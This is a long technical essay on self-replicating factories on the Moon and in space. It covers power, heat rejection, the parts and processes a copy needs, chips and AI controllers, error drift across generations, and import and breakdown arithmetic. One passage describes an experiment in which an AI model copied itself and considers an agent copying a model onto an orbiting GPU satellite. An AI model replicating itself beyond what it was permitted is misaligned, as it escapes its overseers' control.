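A nuclear reactor works through the night and at any distance from the Sun, but small ones are heavy for the power they produce. According to Switchgear Magazine's *NASA seeks industry input on fission power*, NASA wanted a lunar reactor that would generate at least 100 kilowatts and weigh less than 15 tonnes, or about 6.7 watts per kilogram. If such reactors made up the same share of a factory's mass as the NASA solar roof does, the factory would have about 1.5 watts for each kilogram of its mass and would take at least seven and a half years to double.

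Larger reactors should produce much more power per kilogram. Shubov collects designs for space reactors that would produce about 60 watts per kilogram at 5 megawatts and 90 at 100 megawatts. At 60 watts per kilogram, a reactor would produce more power for its mass than solar panels beyond about one and a half times Earth's distance from the Sun, roughly the orbit of Mars. Shubov recommends solar cells for the Moon and nuclear power for Mars. But nobody has built a space reactor this large, so his figures are far less certain than those for solar panels.

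All of these reactors would come from Earth. The NASA team rejected nuclear power for its other design, a general-purpose factory that might need gigawatts, because a single plant would be "excessively massive" and hard to replicate. But Ellery argues, in a paper on how to search for traces of alien probes, that machines could build reactors from lunar resources. He suggests that if such probes had run reactors on the Moon, they would have left unusual ratios of thorium to neodymium and barium.

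Ellery's model is Magnox, a type of reactor that Britain began building in the 1950s. Magnox reactors run on natural uranium, so they don't need an enrichment plant, which is one of the most difficult parts of the nuclear industry. They use graphite to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going, a magnesium alloy to encase the fuel, and carbon dioxide to carry away the heat. All the elements they need exist on the Moon.

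But the quantities are a serious obstacle. Each of the first Magnox reactors, at Calder Hall in England, contained over 1,000 tonnes of graphite and over 100 tonnes of uranium, and generated roughly 40 megawatts of electricity. Getting 1,000 tonnes of carbon from average lunar soil would mean processing 11.5 million tonnes of it. Heating that soil to release the carbon would take as much energy as the reactor's electrical output over eight years, unless the factory reused the heat or got it from mirrors. Carbon-rich asteroids would be a far better source, since about 31,000 tonnes of their material would supply the same amount of carbon.

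Uranium would take even more digging. The Moon's most uranium-rich regions contain around 2 parts per million, so getting 100 tonnes would mean extracting all the uranium from 50 million tonnes of soil. A large copper mine on Earth moves that much rock in about eight months, but a small factory couldn't.

Making the reactor smaller doesn't solve this, because a reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a minimum amount of fuel and graphite to sustain a reaction. The first one, built in Chicago in 1942, produced almost no power but still contained about 350 tonnes of graphite, more than three times the mass of the NASA seed. Ellery's idea is therefore plausible for a large industry that already handles millions of tonnes of material, but not for the first few generations of a small factory.

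Importing enriched fuel would be much easier. At 25 per cent efficiency, generating 1 megawatt of electricity for a year uses up only about 1.5 kilograms of uranium, though a reactor must hold much more than that to run. The factory could make the heavy, simple parts, such as shielding and radiators, and import the fuel.

### NASA's plans for a lunar reactor

NASA has scaled back its plans in the past year. In August 2025, it said it would put a reactor on the Moon by the first quarter of fiscal year 2030 (October to December 2029) (NASA, 2025). In January 2026, it renewed its partnership with the US Department of Energy, again with 2030 as the target (NASA, 2026). In March 2026, it decided to reassess its approach and closed the draft call for partners on the 100-kilowatt project (update to NASA's *Fission Surface Power System Second Draft Announcement for Partnership Proposals*, 2025).

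On 23 November 2026 NASA asked companies to propose designs for Lunar Reactor-1, which would generate 20 kilowatts near the Moon's south pole for at least five years. Proposals are due on 21 December, and NASA wants the reactor ready for launch by 2030. The first test unit will use electric heaters instead of nuclear fuel, and EconoTimes' *NASA Seeks 20-Kilowatt Reactor Design for a Future Moon Base* (2026) reports that NASA has allowed 18 months for testing hardware. Jspace News reports that the agency also hopes to launch a spacecraft towards Mars in late 2028 with a reactor of the same output.

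Lunar Reactor-1 is meant to power a base rather than a factory. At 540 MJ per kilogram, its whole output would make about 1.2 tonnes of machinery a year, and powering the NASA seed would take 85 such reactors. But it could be very useful for helping a solar-powered factory survive the lunar night. Supplying 20 kilowatts through one lunar night would take about 36 tonnes of batteries, more than twice the mass limit for the earlier reactor with five times the power.

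### Getting rid of heat in a vacuum

Factories on Earth lose heat to air and water. In a vacuum, the only way to lose heat for good is to radiate it away, and the Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the amount:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

Here P is the power radiated in watts, A is the area in square metres, and T is the temperature in kelvins, which start at absolute zero (300 K is 27°C). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, and ε is the emissivity, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well a surface radiates. Because T is raised to the fourth power, doubling the temperature cuts the area needed to a sixteenth. The areas below are for one side of a radiator with an emissivity of 0.9.

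| Radiator temperature | Typical source of heat | Area needed for 1 megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27°C) | Batteries, robots | 2,400 m² |
| 330 K (57°C) | Computer chips | 1,650 m² |
| 600 K (327°C) | Hot chemical processes | 150 m² |
| 840 K (567°C) | Exhaust of a space power turbine | 39 m² |
| 1,870 K (1,600°C) | Molten rock | 1.6 m² |

A panel that radiates from both sides needs half the area. But these figures assume that the radiator faces cold, empty space. On the Moon it also absorbs sunlight and heat from the ground, which can reach about 120°C at noon near the equator. If it absorbs as much heat as it would from surroundings at 250 K, a radiator at 300 K needs nearly twice the area.

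A furnace loses heat too easily. One square metre of exposed molten rock at 1,600°C radiates about 630 kilowatts, so the furnace needs good insulation, but a very small radiator can shed the heat that escapes at that temperature. Cooling the products is slower. A blackened steel plate one centimetre thick takes about 9 minutes to cool from 1,500 to 600 K by radiation, then over an hour more to reach 300 K. Bare, shiny metal takes several times longer because it radiates poorly. To handle its castings quickly, a factory must press them against something cold or run coolant through the moulds, and it then needs a large, cool radiator to shed that heat.

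Most of a reactor's heat never becomes electricity. Shubov describes turbines driven by potassium vapor that are about 14 per cent efficient, so they give off about six watts of heat for every watt of electricity. A hotter radiator can be smaller, but it leaves less of a temperature difference to drive the turbine. For an ideal engine, the radiator is smallest when its temperature in kelvins is three quarters of the heat source's. With a source at 850°C, that is about 570°C, which is within the range of 520 to 670°C at which the potassium turbines he cites release their heat.

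Even so, the radiators are heavy. Shubov gives 2.5 to 4 kilograms per kilowatt of heat, which comes to 15 to 24 kilograms per kilowatt of electricity for a turbine that is 14 per cent efficient. That is more than the 11 to 16 kilograms per kilowatt he quotes for an entire large power station. His figures for the whole station can be right only if it has more efficient engines or lighter radiators, so they are probably optimistic for anything a factory builds itself.

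**Computers running AI.** Chips have to stay fairly cool, so they need a large radiator area for each watt of heat. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter needs two servers, which together have 16 GPUs and use about 20 kilowatts at full load. They would need only 33 square metres of radiator at 330 K, but would use the entire output of Lunar Reactor-1. In the NASA seed they would use just over 1 per cent of the power, less than the 37 kilowatts the team had allowed for its central computer. One capable model would therefore use little of the power of a factory that size, but a separate one for every robot would use a lot.

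A heat pump could shrink the radiator by raising the chips' heat to a higher temperature, but with solar power it isn't worth doing. Raising 1 megawatt of heat from 330 to 600 K takes at least another 0.82 megawatts of power. This would save about 1,400 square metres of radiator but require at least 5,500 square metres of extra solar panels like those in the NASA design.

A solar-powered factory near Earth's distance from the Sun needs more area to collect energy than to radiate it away as waste heat. A square metre of the NASA roof supplies 150 watts, while a square metre of radiator at 300 K gives off over 400 watts. The NASA team judged that the open design with this roof would lose waste heat easily, but that a factory inside domes under several metres of soil would not.

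Heat becomes the harder limit when a factory grows very fast. A factory that uses 500 MJ to make each kilogram would need 570 watts per kilogram of its own mass to double in a week. Two-sided radiators at 300 K with a mass of 5 kilograms per square metre release about 165 watts per kilogram, so the factory would need about 3.5 kilograms of radiator for every kilogram of its total mass, which is impossible. If radiators made up a tenth of the mass, they could release 16.5 watts per kilogram of factory, and the factory could double in about 8 months. To grow much faster, it would have to release most of its heat at higher temperatures or use far less energy for each kilogram it makes.

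## The number of different parts and processes a copy needs

A factory can have all the elements and energy it needs and still fail to copy itself because it can't make one kind of part. Every part requires a tool, and the factory must also make the parts for that tool. Fairly simple workshops can make motors and gears, but computer chips are much harder to make, and a factory run by AI needs a lot of them.

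### When the list of parts stops growing

The NASA team of 1980 worked out when such a list comes to an end. Suppose a design starts with N₀ kinds of part, and making each kind brings in r new kinds on average, because of the tools it requires. The full list then has

N = N₀ × (1 + r + r² + …) = N₀ / (1 − r)

kinds of part, as long as r is less than 1. If r is 1 or more, the list never ends, so *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* makes an average below one the condition for closure. A design that starts with 1,000 kinds of part ends with 2,000 if r is 0.5, 10,000 if r is 0.9 and 100,000 if r is 0.99.

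In practice r falls as the list grows, because most tools can make many things. The first shaft requires a lathe, which may have hundreds of parts, but the same lathe can make the next thousand kinds of shaft. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro, whose reasoning the NASA study reproduces, therefore argued that a finite set of machines can make any machine part. All existing machines contain a finite number of kinds of part, many of them variations on shafts, motors and wiring. Making them takes fewer operations than there are parts, and even fewer machines.

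The argument is sound, but it doesn't show that the set of machines is small. The world's industry is also a finite set of machines, and according to the NASA study, the minimum size of a self-sufficient "machine economy" is unknown.

The number of different parts matters more than the total. William Stevens simulated a machine that builds a copy of itself from a disorganised supply of parts. Of the machine's 59,504 parts, 49,152 (83 per cent) make up its memory. If memory repeats the same few elements thousands of times, a factory that can make one section of it can make the rest.

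### An electric motor, part by part

In *Are self replicating machines feasible*, Ellery treats the electric motor as the central problem of self-replication because drills, pumps, lathes, rovers and robot arms all need one. In a typical small motor, current in coils of wire magnetises the steel core they are wound around, and fixed magnets turn the core by attracting and repelling it.

| Part | Possible material | What the factory needs to make it |
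|---|---|---|
| Core | Thin layers of silicon steel with insulation between them | A rolling mill and stamping dies, or a metal printer |
| Coils | Aluminium or copper wire | Dies harder than the wire, a drawing machine, a winding machine |
| Insulation | Silicone, glass or porcelain | A chemical plant or a kiln |
| Magnets | Alloy of aluminium, nickel, cobalt and iron | A furnace and a strong electromagnet |
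| Bearings | Hardened steel balls and rings | A precision grinder, abrasives, gauges |
| Lubricant | Talc or silicone oil | A mill or a chemical plant |

Some of these branches lead back to machines already on the list. Making a bearing requires a grinder, and the grinder's motor contains bearings. Closure depends on loops like this, although the first grinder still has to come from Earth.

The insulation leads much further afield. In Ellery's scheme, making silicone for flexible wires from gases trapped in lunar soil takes five reactions:

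1. Methane and steam react over nickel at 850°C and about 40 times Earth's atmospheric pressure to form carbon monoxide and hydrogen.
2. These two gases form methanol over aluminium oxide.
3. Methanol reacts with hydrochloric acid to form chloromethane.
4. Chloromethane reacts with silicon in the presence of copper.
5. Water turns the result into silicone and releases the acid for reuse.

The factory now needs several reactors and three catalysts to make the thin coating on a wire. The reactors need valves, seals, heaters, pressure gauges and pumps, and the pumps need motors.

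The lubricant branches too, since silicone oils tend to evaporate in a vacuum, which is Ellery's reason for preferring talc there.

Changing the motor design can eliminate some parts and processes, but it often adds others. In a 2016 paper, Ellery favors a motor with coils in place of the permanent magnets, so that the fixed and moving parts use the same layered steel. Such a motor needs brushes, which are sliding contacts that carry current to the moving part, and ordinary carbon brushes wear out quickly in a vacuum. A switched reluctance motor has no permanent magnets, no brushes and no coils on the moving part, but it needs an electronic controller to switch the fixed coils on and off at exactly the right moments.

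### Why chips would come last

A chip begins as a slice of silicon with no more than about one foreign atom per billion. The silicon that Blue Origin has made from simulated lunar soil is more than 99.999 per cent pure. That is pure enough for solar cells, but it could contain 10,000 times as many impurities as the silicon used for chips can.

The chip factory, or fab, then builds transistors and wiring in layers. For each layer, machines coat the slice with a light-sensitive film, project a pattern onto it, add or etch away material, and clean and inspect the result. Ellery counts about 30 different physical and chemical processes, which a fab repeats many times. In a 2021 report, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association counted 400 to 1,400 steps in total, depending on the chip. The steps take about 12 weeks on average and use more than 50 types of equipment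 and up to 300 materials and other inputs.

As in robot assembly, small failure rates compound over many steps. If a chip takes 1,000 steps to make and one fault ruins it, a fab where each step succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time gets 37 per cent of its chips right. If each step succeeds 99.99 per cent of the time, it gets 90 per cent right.

The equipment is also enormous. Fabs project the finest patterns with extreme-ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML. One of these machines weighs about 180 tonnes, contains more than 100,000 parts and uses around a megawatt. It has nearly twice the mass of the whole NASA seed factory and would use more than half the factory's power, yet it does only one of the fab's jobs. ASML depends on roughly 5,000 suppliers, each with tools and suppliers of its own.

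Chips are therefore the obvious thing to bring from Earth. In the first set of machines that Metzger and colleagues would send to the Moon, all the electronics together come to about 390 kilograms out of 7.7 tonnes, or 5 per cent, and the chips are a small part of that. Their plan replaces these imports in order of difficulty:

- The second generation of machines gets complete electronics boxes from Earth.
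- The third makes its own circuit boards and simple components but imports the chips.
- The fourth builds the machines that will make chips, along with dust-free laboratories to house them.
- The fifth makes its own chips.

Chip-making machines are hard to build on Earth, so they would be hard to build on the Moon even if robots eventually build them there as easily as people do on Earth, as Metzger and colleagues expect. Extreme-ultraviolet machines took decades to develop, and even with the finished designs, a lunar industry would have to reproduce the work of thousands of specialised suppliers.

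Older kinds of chip would be much more realistic to make. The 1980 NASA plan allowed about 7 tonnes of equipment and 20 kilowatts for making electronics, when chip features were hundreds of times larger than today's smallest. In 2021 the American hobbyist Sam Zeloof made chips with 100 transistors each in a garage, although he started from silicon slices and chemicals that others had purified. Chips like these could control a motor or a valve but couldn't run a large AI model.

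Comparing a replicator's complexity with a chip's can be misleading. Foresight Institute's *Study finds self-replicating nanomachines feasible* reports a conclusion from work for NASA that a useful self-replicating machine could be less complex than a Pentium 4, a processor with tens of millions of transistors. That may well be true, but if the machine contains such a processor, it can't make its own most complex part.

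Withholding imported chips would stop machines from replicating when they shouldn't, as long as they couldn't make their own chips. Ellery and Eiben, in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve?*, propose withholding salt from Earth and asteroid metals from a central store for the same purpose.

### The computers an AI controller needs

A factory run by a large AI model has to give each replica a computer as well as a copy of the software. Copying a trillion-parameter model takes only hours, but the replica also needs two GPU servers to run it.

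| Controller | Mass | Power | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microcontroller chip | About a gram | Under 1 watt | Run a fixed program for one motor or valve |
| Apollo Guidance Computer, 1960s | 32 kg | 55 watts | Navigate one spacecraft |
| Robot computer with 64 gigabytes of memory | Under 1 kg | 15–60 watts | Run a model of about 30 billion parameters, slowly |
| Two servers with 16 GPUs in total | 260 kg | 20 kilowatts | Run a trillion-parameter model |
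| Radio link to Earth | A few kilograms | Tens of watts | Receive commands from people or a model on Earth |

The two servers also need about 150 kilograms of solar power equipment, at 130 watts per kilogram, and about 165 kilograms of radiators, at 5 kilograms per square metre. Including the servers, the total is nearly 600 kilograms, or 0.6 per cent of the NASA seed's mass, and the model switches off at night. Newer GPUs have more memory, so a single server of about 140 kilograms and 14 kilowatts can hold the same model.

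The factory could make much of this mass itself, including frames, heat sinks and cables. But the 16 main GPU chips require the most advanced chip fabrication plants on Earth, even though they weigh only about 24 grams together. Each chip measures about 8 square centimetres and is less than a millimetre thick.

Most of the factory's machines don't need a large model. A cheap microcontroller can keep a furnace at the right temperature or move an arm along a planned path, while one large model plans the work and deals with faults. So each replica needs one pair of servers and many simple chips.

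Near the Moon, the large model could stay on Earth, because signals take about 2.5 seconds to go there and back. Metzger and colleagues propose that human operators work in a virtual copy of the site while robots imitate them, and they think this would be adequate even for screwing parts together by hand. They mainly worry that a growing factory would need a growing and expensive workforce of operators. AI models could replace most of those operators now, and running them on Earth would avoid sending any large servers, though the factory would still depend on Earth for instructions.

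Remote control becomes much less useful farther from Earth. A radio signal takes about 6 to 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, and the round trip to the main asteroid belt can take an hour. A robot there either carries a computer capable of dealing with a dropped part or a jammed drill, or works very slowly while it waits for instructions.

### AI computers already in orbit

An AI agent could copy itself into space only if a suitable computer were already there. The first satellites with powerful AI hardware went up in 2025. In May, China launched 12 satellites of a planned computing network, carrying an 8-billion-parameter AI model. In November, the American company Starcloud launched a 60-kilogram satellite with one H100 GPU, which ran a version of Google's Gemma model and trained a very small language model on the works of Shakespeare.

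The H100 on the Starcloud satellite has 80 gigabytes of memory, the same as the target computer in the Fudan experiment. The 14-billion-parameter model that copied itself in that experiment would fit on the satellite, and an agent could copy it there if it had permission to send and start it. The agent would have to upload the model's 28 gigabytes over the operator's radio link, which could take far longer than the few minutes needed between servers on the ground.

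Companies plan to put far more computing power in orbit. Google announced in November 2025 that it would launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. In radiation tests, the chips' memory began to show errors only after nearly three times the dose that Google expected over five years in orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to launch up to a million data-center satellites. If these plans succeed, software will be able to run in many more places in space, but all the computers will still come from factories on Earth.

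### Fewer materials and standard parts

Designers can shorten the list of parts by using fewer materials. The NASA team calculated how much lunar soil a factory must process to get all the elements needed for one kilogram of output. A factory that used 84 elements in the same proportions as American industry would need 2,984 kilograms of soil. The team's own lunar design used 18 elements and needed 45 kilograms.

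Using standard parts for several jobs would also reduce the number of production lines the factory needs. In slides for NASA, Ellery proposes using the motor as a flywheel to store energy, and using vacuum tubes (glass or ceramic tubes in which electrons flow through a vacuum) to turn heat into electricity. A related device could melt metal for a 3D printer with a beam of electrons. The factory would lose some efficiency, however. Ellery expects the tubes to turn about 15 per cent of the heat into electricity, while good solar cells convert about 21 per cent of sunlight.

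Cruder materials also make machines heavier. Metzger and colleagues assume that the first machines made on the Moon would have 2.5 times the mass of the originals from Earth, because they would contain poor alloys. If the mass produced per hour stayed the same, each machine would take 2.5 times as long to make.

### What 3D printing can replace

A 3D printer can make many shapes without a separate mould or cutting tool for each one, so a copy doesn't need those tools or the processes that make them. The RepRap printer already makes many of its own plastic parts this way. Printers are slow, though, and most work with only one class of material.

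The European Space Agency has tested metal printing in orbit with a 180-kilogram printer built by Airbus. The printer reached the International Space Station in February 2024 and made its first complete part that summer by melting stainless-steel wire with a laser. Each part weighs less than 250 grams and takes two to four weeks, partly because noise rules limit printing to four hours a day. Even at two weeks per part, the printer would need about 28 years to print its own mass, or nearly five if it ran around the clock. It was built to study how metal solidifies in weightlessness, so its speed is weak evidence of how fast a production printer could be. The test does show that metal printing works in orbit, at least with prepared wire from Earth.

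Printed parts are also too rough for many uses. Common printers build in layers between 0.05 and 0.1 millimetres thick, while the clearance inside a small bearing is around 0.01 millimetres. Ellery's first printed motor, which used wires that shrink when heated instead of coils, had too much friction between its plastic parts because of the layers. In *How to Build a Biological Machine Using Engineering Materials and Methods* (2020), Ellery accepts that milling machines may have to finish printed surfaces.

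The same paper describes the group's attempts to print an ordinary motor. A rotor core made of plastic filled with iron particles worked. Coils made of plastic filled with copper carried small currents but melted at the power a motor needs. The group replaced them with copper foil, which worked in a flat motor but was difficult to wind for a more conventional design. The magnets came from a different printer at a laboratory in the United States. By 2020 the group had made most of the components in some form but had not finished a fully printed motor, and people still assembled the parts.

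A self-copying factory that could print a complete motor would need many fewer parts, and the failures to print one so far look like ordinary engineering problems. But Ellery goes too far when he argues that it could then print almost any machine. His parts came from several printing processes, so the factory would have to copy several kinds of printer, and it would still need another way to make electronics.

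### Electronics without a chip factory

According to Space.com's *Self-Replicating 3D Printers Could Build Moon Bases, Fight Global Warming*, Ellery thinks it would be "virtually impossible" to make solid-state electronics on the Moon. He would instead use vacuum tubes, which computers used before transistors. A tube needs only a few materials, mainly tungsten, nickel, glass or ceramic, and an alloy for the wires. Tubes also withstand radiation well, and one in a BBC transmitter ran for 232,592 hours (more than 26 years).

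The drawbacks of vacuum tubes are their size and power use. According to Ellery and Eiben, the 8051, a simple processor from 1980, has 2,200 logic gates. At two tubes per gate, a tube version would need 4,400 tubes. If each tube used one watt, the computer would use 4.4 kilowatts. Even if the tubes lasted as long on average as the one at the BBC, one would fail about every two days. An H100 GPU has 80 billion transistors, and replacing each with a one-watt tube would take 80 gigawatts, which makes tubes impractical for running a large AI model.

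Ellery proposes avoiding general-purpose computers. His printer would make a separate circuit for each task, each a small network of electronic neurons. His group built a two-neuron circuit that steered a desktop robot around obstacles. Ellery and Eiben point to a species of nematode worm that survives with 302 neurons.

Copying even that worm's network in tubes would take many parts and a lot of power. Each of Ellery's neurons has three amplifiers, and a common 1950s amplifier design used four tubes, so 302 neurons would need about 3,600 tubes. They would draw about 3.6 kilowatts, nearly a fifth of the power of the two servers that can run a trillion-parameter model. Tubes would be reasonable for a few simple controls, but Ellery and Eiben acknowledged that they had not yet printed one.

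Jensen's plan for turning an asteroid into a space station uses no electronics in most machines. Robots called spiders use technology from the 18th and 19th centuries to build simple mechanical devices that repeat one task. In his simulation, four spiders sent from Earth multiply to 3,000 in 12 years and make more than 23,500 other pieces of equipment. Only the spiders and their base station have microprocessors, which come from several thousand circuit boards on the first spacecraft.

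This plan needs few chips, since almost nine machines in ten have none. But a machine with a fixed mechanical program can't adjust when a rock is too large or a part is out of place, so the spiders have to handle everything unusual. The supply of circuit boards also limits how many spiders there can be. Jensen's figures come from a simulation, and nobody has tried to build such a system.

### A probe that carries its chips

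*Near-Term Self-replicating Probes* (Borgue and Hein, 2020) describes a design for a small spacecraft that would copy most of itself from asteroid material. It would make the structures and mechanical parts, and bring the computers, sensors, radios, solar cells, optics and wiring from Earth. A robotic arm would collect the material and later assemble the parts. The probe would have 18 square metres of solar panels and a mass of less than 100 kilograms, not counting the spare components for its copies.

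The need to copy the printer affected which one Borgue and Hein chose. A laser printer makes strong metal parts but has a mass of over 100 kilograms and uses a kilowatt. They chose a printer that extrudes a clay of metal powder and an organic binder. It has a mass of 5 kilograms, uses 50 watts and is much easier to copy. However, its parts tend to shrink and have rough surfaces, and it can't make thin layers such as solar sails.

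Borgue and Hein say the probe can replicate 70 per cent of its mass, but their breakdown gives 47 kilograms of replicated parts and 23 kilograms of imported ones, which is 67 per cent. Even this is probably too high, because the 47 kilograms appear to include the entire mining and printing modules, while another table in the paper lists those modules' circuits, power cables and electrical parts as imports from Earth. If such parts made up a fifth of the two modules' 45 kilograms, the replicated share would be about 54 per cent.

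Replication ends when the stored components run out. Borgue and Hein think the design would be worthwhile for missions that need more than about a dozen probes. They kept the probe small partly because they thought AI in 2020 couldn't manage a large mining and manufacturing operation. AI has improved greatly since then, but better control would require more of the parts the probe can't make. Its control and communication equipment uses 17 watts, less than a thousandth of the power the two AI servers need.

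### Accuracy over generations

A machine tool can make a tool more accurate than itself. In 1775 the English ironmaster John Wilkinson bored steam-engine cylinders to within about a millimetre, excellent for the time. By the 1850s the engineer Joseph Whitworth could measure differences of a millionth of an inch. Engineers made this progress by using less accurate tools to make more accurate ones.

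Flat metal plates, which engineers use as a reference for making other things straight, show how this is possible. A worker rubs two plates together and scrapes away the high spots until they match. They might not be flat, because a bulge in one can fit a hollow in the other. The worker therefore uses three plates and matches them in every pair. If a, b and c are the heights of the bulges, with a hollow counting as negative, then

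a + b = 0, b + c = 0 and a + c = 0

The only solution is that all three are zero, so the plates must be flat. The worker needs no flat surface to begin with.

A nut that grips 25 threads of a screw averages out their random errors, so it moves about five times more evenly than a nut that follows a single thread. A lathe that uses this nut can then cut a better screw for the next lathe.

If each generation of machines passes on only the sizes of its own tools, errors build up. With a random error of s per generation and a constant error of d in one direction, the typical random error after n generations is s × √n, and the constant errors add up to n × d. If s is 5 thousandths of a millimetre and d is 2 thousandths, then after ten generations the random error is about 16 thousandths and the constant error is 20. Each is larger than the clearance in a small bearing, so new parts might no longer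 fit old machines.

To stop this drift, every generation has to check its tools against something that doesn't change. The factory could bring steel gauges from Earth, but gauges wear, and each replica would need its own. Light is a better standard because a given kind of atom emits the same wavelengths everywhere. From 1960 to 1983, the international definition of the metre was based on light from krypton lamps. A factory that can make vacuum tubes might be able to make such a lamp, but it would also need accurate optics and a few milligrams of the right element.

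The instructions are easier to protect because they are digital. If each bit has a one-in-a-million chance of changing during copying, a factory can make three copies and take a majority vote for each bit. The vote is wrong only if at least two of the three copies have the same bit wrong, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. More efficient codes give the same protection with less extra data.

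Ellery and Eiben regard an error rate of one bit in a billion as routine for space systems and one in 10¹⁵ as desirable. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter has 8 trillion bits, so each copy would contain about 8,000 wrong bits at the routine rate. At the desirable rate, only about one copy in 125 would contain any. A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, would reveal nearly all of these errors, and the factory could copy the damaged section again.

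Ellery's printed neurons fall between the two cases. The design is digital, but each physical circuit comes out slightly different and needs adjustment. Ellery and Eiben would rather fix the settings permanently, so that the machines can't learn unintended behavior, but they admit that this conflicts with the need for adjustment. One solution is to have a separate test station adjust each new circuit and then lock its settings.

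A replica can therefore have inaccurate tools even if its instructions are perfect. The NASA team's Fertility Test, in which a replica must make another replica, would catch a serious fault but could miss a gradual loss of accuracy that stops the machines only after ten generations. The factory would also have to measure each new machine tool against the fixed standard before using it to make parts for other machines.

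## How fast a seed factory could grow when some parts come from Earth

A lunar factory that imports some of its parts can keep doubling only if the shipments from Earth double too. Breakdowns raise imports because replacements for broken machines also contain imported parts. Designers of such factories have projected growth of a hundredfold or more within about two decades, but those projections assume particular copying speeds and machines that seldom fail.

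### The cost of imports

If c is the closure ratio, Earth supplies a share 1 − c of everything the factory builds. A seed factory of mass M₀ that doubles n times builds M₀ × (2ⁿ − 1) of new machinery, so its total imports are

I = (1 − c) × M₀ × (2ⁿ − 1)

A 100-tonne seed that doubles ten times builds 102,300 tonnes. The table converts the imports into Moon landings. SpaceX says its Starship will be able to land 100 tonnes of cargo there, and Blue Origin designed its smaller Blue Moon Mark 1 lander to carry 3 tonnes.

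| Closure ratio | Imports over ten doublings | Starship landings | Mark 1 landings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10,230 tonnes | 103 | 3,410 |
| 96% | 4,092 tonnes | 41 | 1,364 |
| 99% | 1,023 tonnes | 11 | 341 |
| 99.9% | 102 tonnes | 2 | 35 |

Each Starship bound for the Moon also needs other Starships to refuel it in Earth orbit. If that takes ten flights per landing, 41 landings require 451 launches in total. SpaceX has advertised lunar deliveries at $100 million per tonne. At that price, delivering the imports would cost about $410 billion at 96 per cent closure and $10 billion at 99.9 per cent.

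Shipments are unlikely to double every year for long. If rockets deliver a fixed mass of parts, S, each year, the factory can build at most S / (1 − c) a year. With shipments of 100 tonnes a year and a closure (c) of 96 per cent, the limit is 2,500 tonnes a year. A factory that could otherwise double every year would reach that limit after about five doublings, when its total mass was roughly 3,600 tonnes, and would then grow by 2,500 tonnes a year.

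A scenario in *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) has a lunar plant copy itself, using about four tonnes of parts from Earth for each copy. After seven doublings there would be 128 plants, and the 127 copies would have needed about 500 tonnes of imports. The plan called for the last six doublings to take less than two years in total. The final doubling would add 64 plants, so about half of the imports would have had to arrive within a few months.

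### The cost of breakdowns

If a factory builds a fraction g of its own mass each year and loses a fraction d to breakdowns, its doubling time is

T = 0.693 / (g − d)

Losses also increase imports, because the factory has to build replacements as well as additions. They multiply the amount it builds over a given number of doublings by g / (g − d). The table shows the effect on a 100-tonne seed with a g of 0.7 per year and 96 per cent closure, if the factory salvages nothing from broken machines.

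| Share lost each year | Doubling time | Time for ten doublings | Imports over ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 years | 10 years | 4,100 tonnes |
| 10% | 1.2 years | 12 years | 4,800 tonnes |
| 30% | 1.7 years | 17 years | 7,200 tonnes |
| 50% | 3.5 years | 35 years | 14,300 tonnes |
| 70% | Never doubles | Never | No growth |

With a fixed supply of parts, breakdowns also limit the factory's size. It stops growing when everything it can build goes into replacements, at a mass of S / ((1 − c) × d). With 100 tonnes of parts a year (S) and 96 per cent closure (c), the limit is 25,000 tonnes if the factory loses 10 per cent of its mass each year (d), and 5,000 tonnes if it loses half.

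Rovers provide the best evidence of how long moving machines last on other worlds without repair. Between 1970 and 2024, four robotic rovers drove on the Moon for longer than one lunar day and night. The Soviet Lunokhod 1 lasted ten months and Lunokhod 2 four months. China's Yutu stopped moving after six weeks, while Yutu-2 lasted about five years. That makes four losses in roughly 6.5 rover-years, or 0.6 per rover per year, but with so few machines the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.6. The six Mars rovers had worked for about 40 rover-years by the end of 2025, with four losses, a lower rate of 0.1 per rover per year.

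A factory's loss rate could be lower than that of rovers because the factory could repair its machines. It could also be higher, because engineers build and test each rover with great care, and no rover has to dig all day or handle molten rock and acid.

Lunar dust is sharp because the Moon has no wind or water to wear it smooth. It gets into joints, scratches seals and covers radiators. Lunokhod 2 probably overheated after soil fell on its radiator. Dust also reduces the power from solar panels. The panels on NASA's InSight lander produced about 5,000 watt-hours a day when the lander reached Mars in 2018. By May 2022, dust had cut that to about 500, and the mission ended that December. A robot that could brush the panels clean might have kept the lander running.

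Near the Moon's equator, the ground temperature swings between about 120°C and well below −100°C every month. Each swing makes materials expand and contract, which can crack solder joints, and the cold can ruin batteries. Radiation flips bits in computer memory and slowly damages chips, which would be the hardest parts of a factory to replace.

Without anyone to make repairs, a small fault can stop a machine for a long time. In December 2016 a mechanism that pushes the drill on NASA's Curiosity rover became unreliable. Engineers spent more than a year working out how to push the drill with the rover's whole arm instead, and the rover collected its next sample in May 2018. A repair robot with a spare motor might have fixed the drill within a day. If robots could repair four out of five failures, a 50 per cent loss rate would fall to 10 per cent, and the doubling time in the table would fall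 from 3.5 years to 1.2 years. But the repair robots would break down too, and some spare parts would have to come from Earth.

### NASA's lunar factory

The 1980 NASA plan grew out of a workshop the year before, where participants compared two ways to make a million tonnes of solar cells from a 100-tonne start on the Moon. According to Freitas and Merkle, the participants estimated that an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years and one that copies itself would take less than 20.

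In the resulting design, robots leave the lander, put up a small solar array and radio beacons, and level the ground. Five paving robots then spend a working year melting soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight. The robots set up a circular factory on this floor, with the main computer at its center. Each half of the circle has its own areas for chemical processing, making parts, and assembly. Mining robots dig a ring-shaped pit around the factory and put the waste back along the pit's inner edge, where the paving robots can cover it as the factory expands.

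The team chose one year as the factory's copying time rather than calculating it, then estimated the mass and power of a factory that could make 100 tonnes in that time. Freitas and Gilbreath give a total mass of 63 to 146 tonnes, including 15 to 76 tonnes for chemical processing. They list 22 tonnes for the solar roof in every case, even though their highest power estimate is 24 times their lowest.

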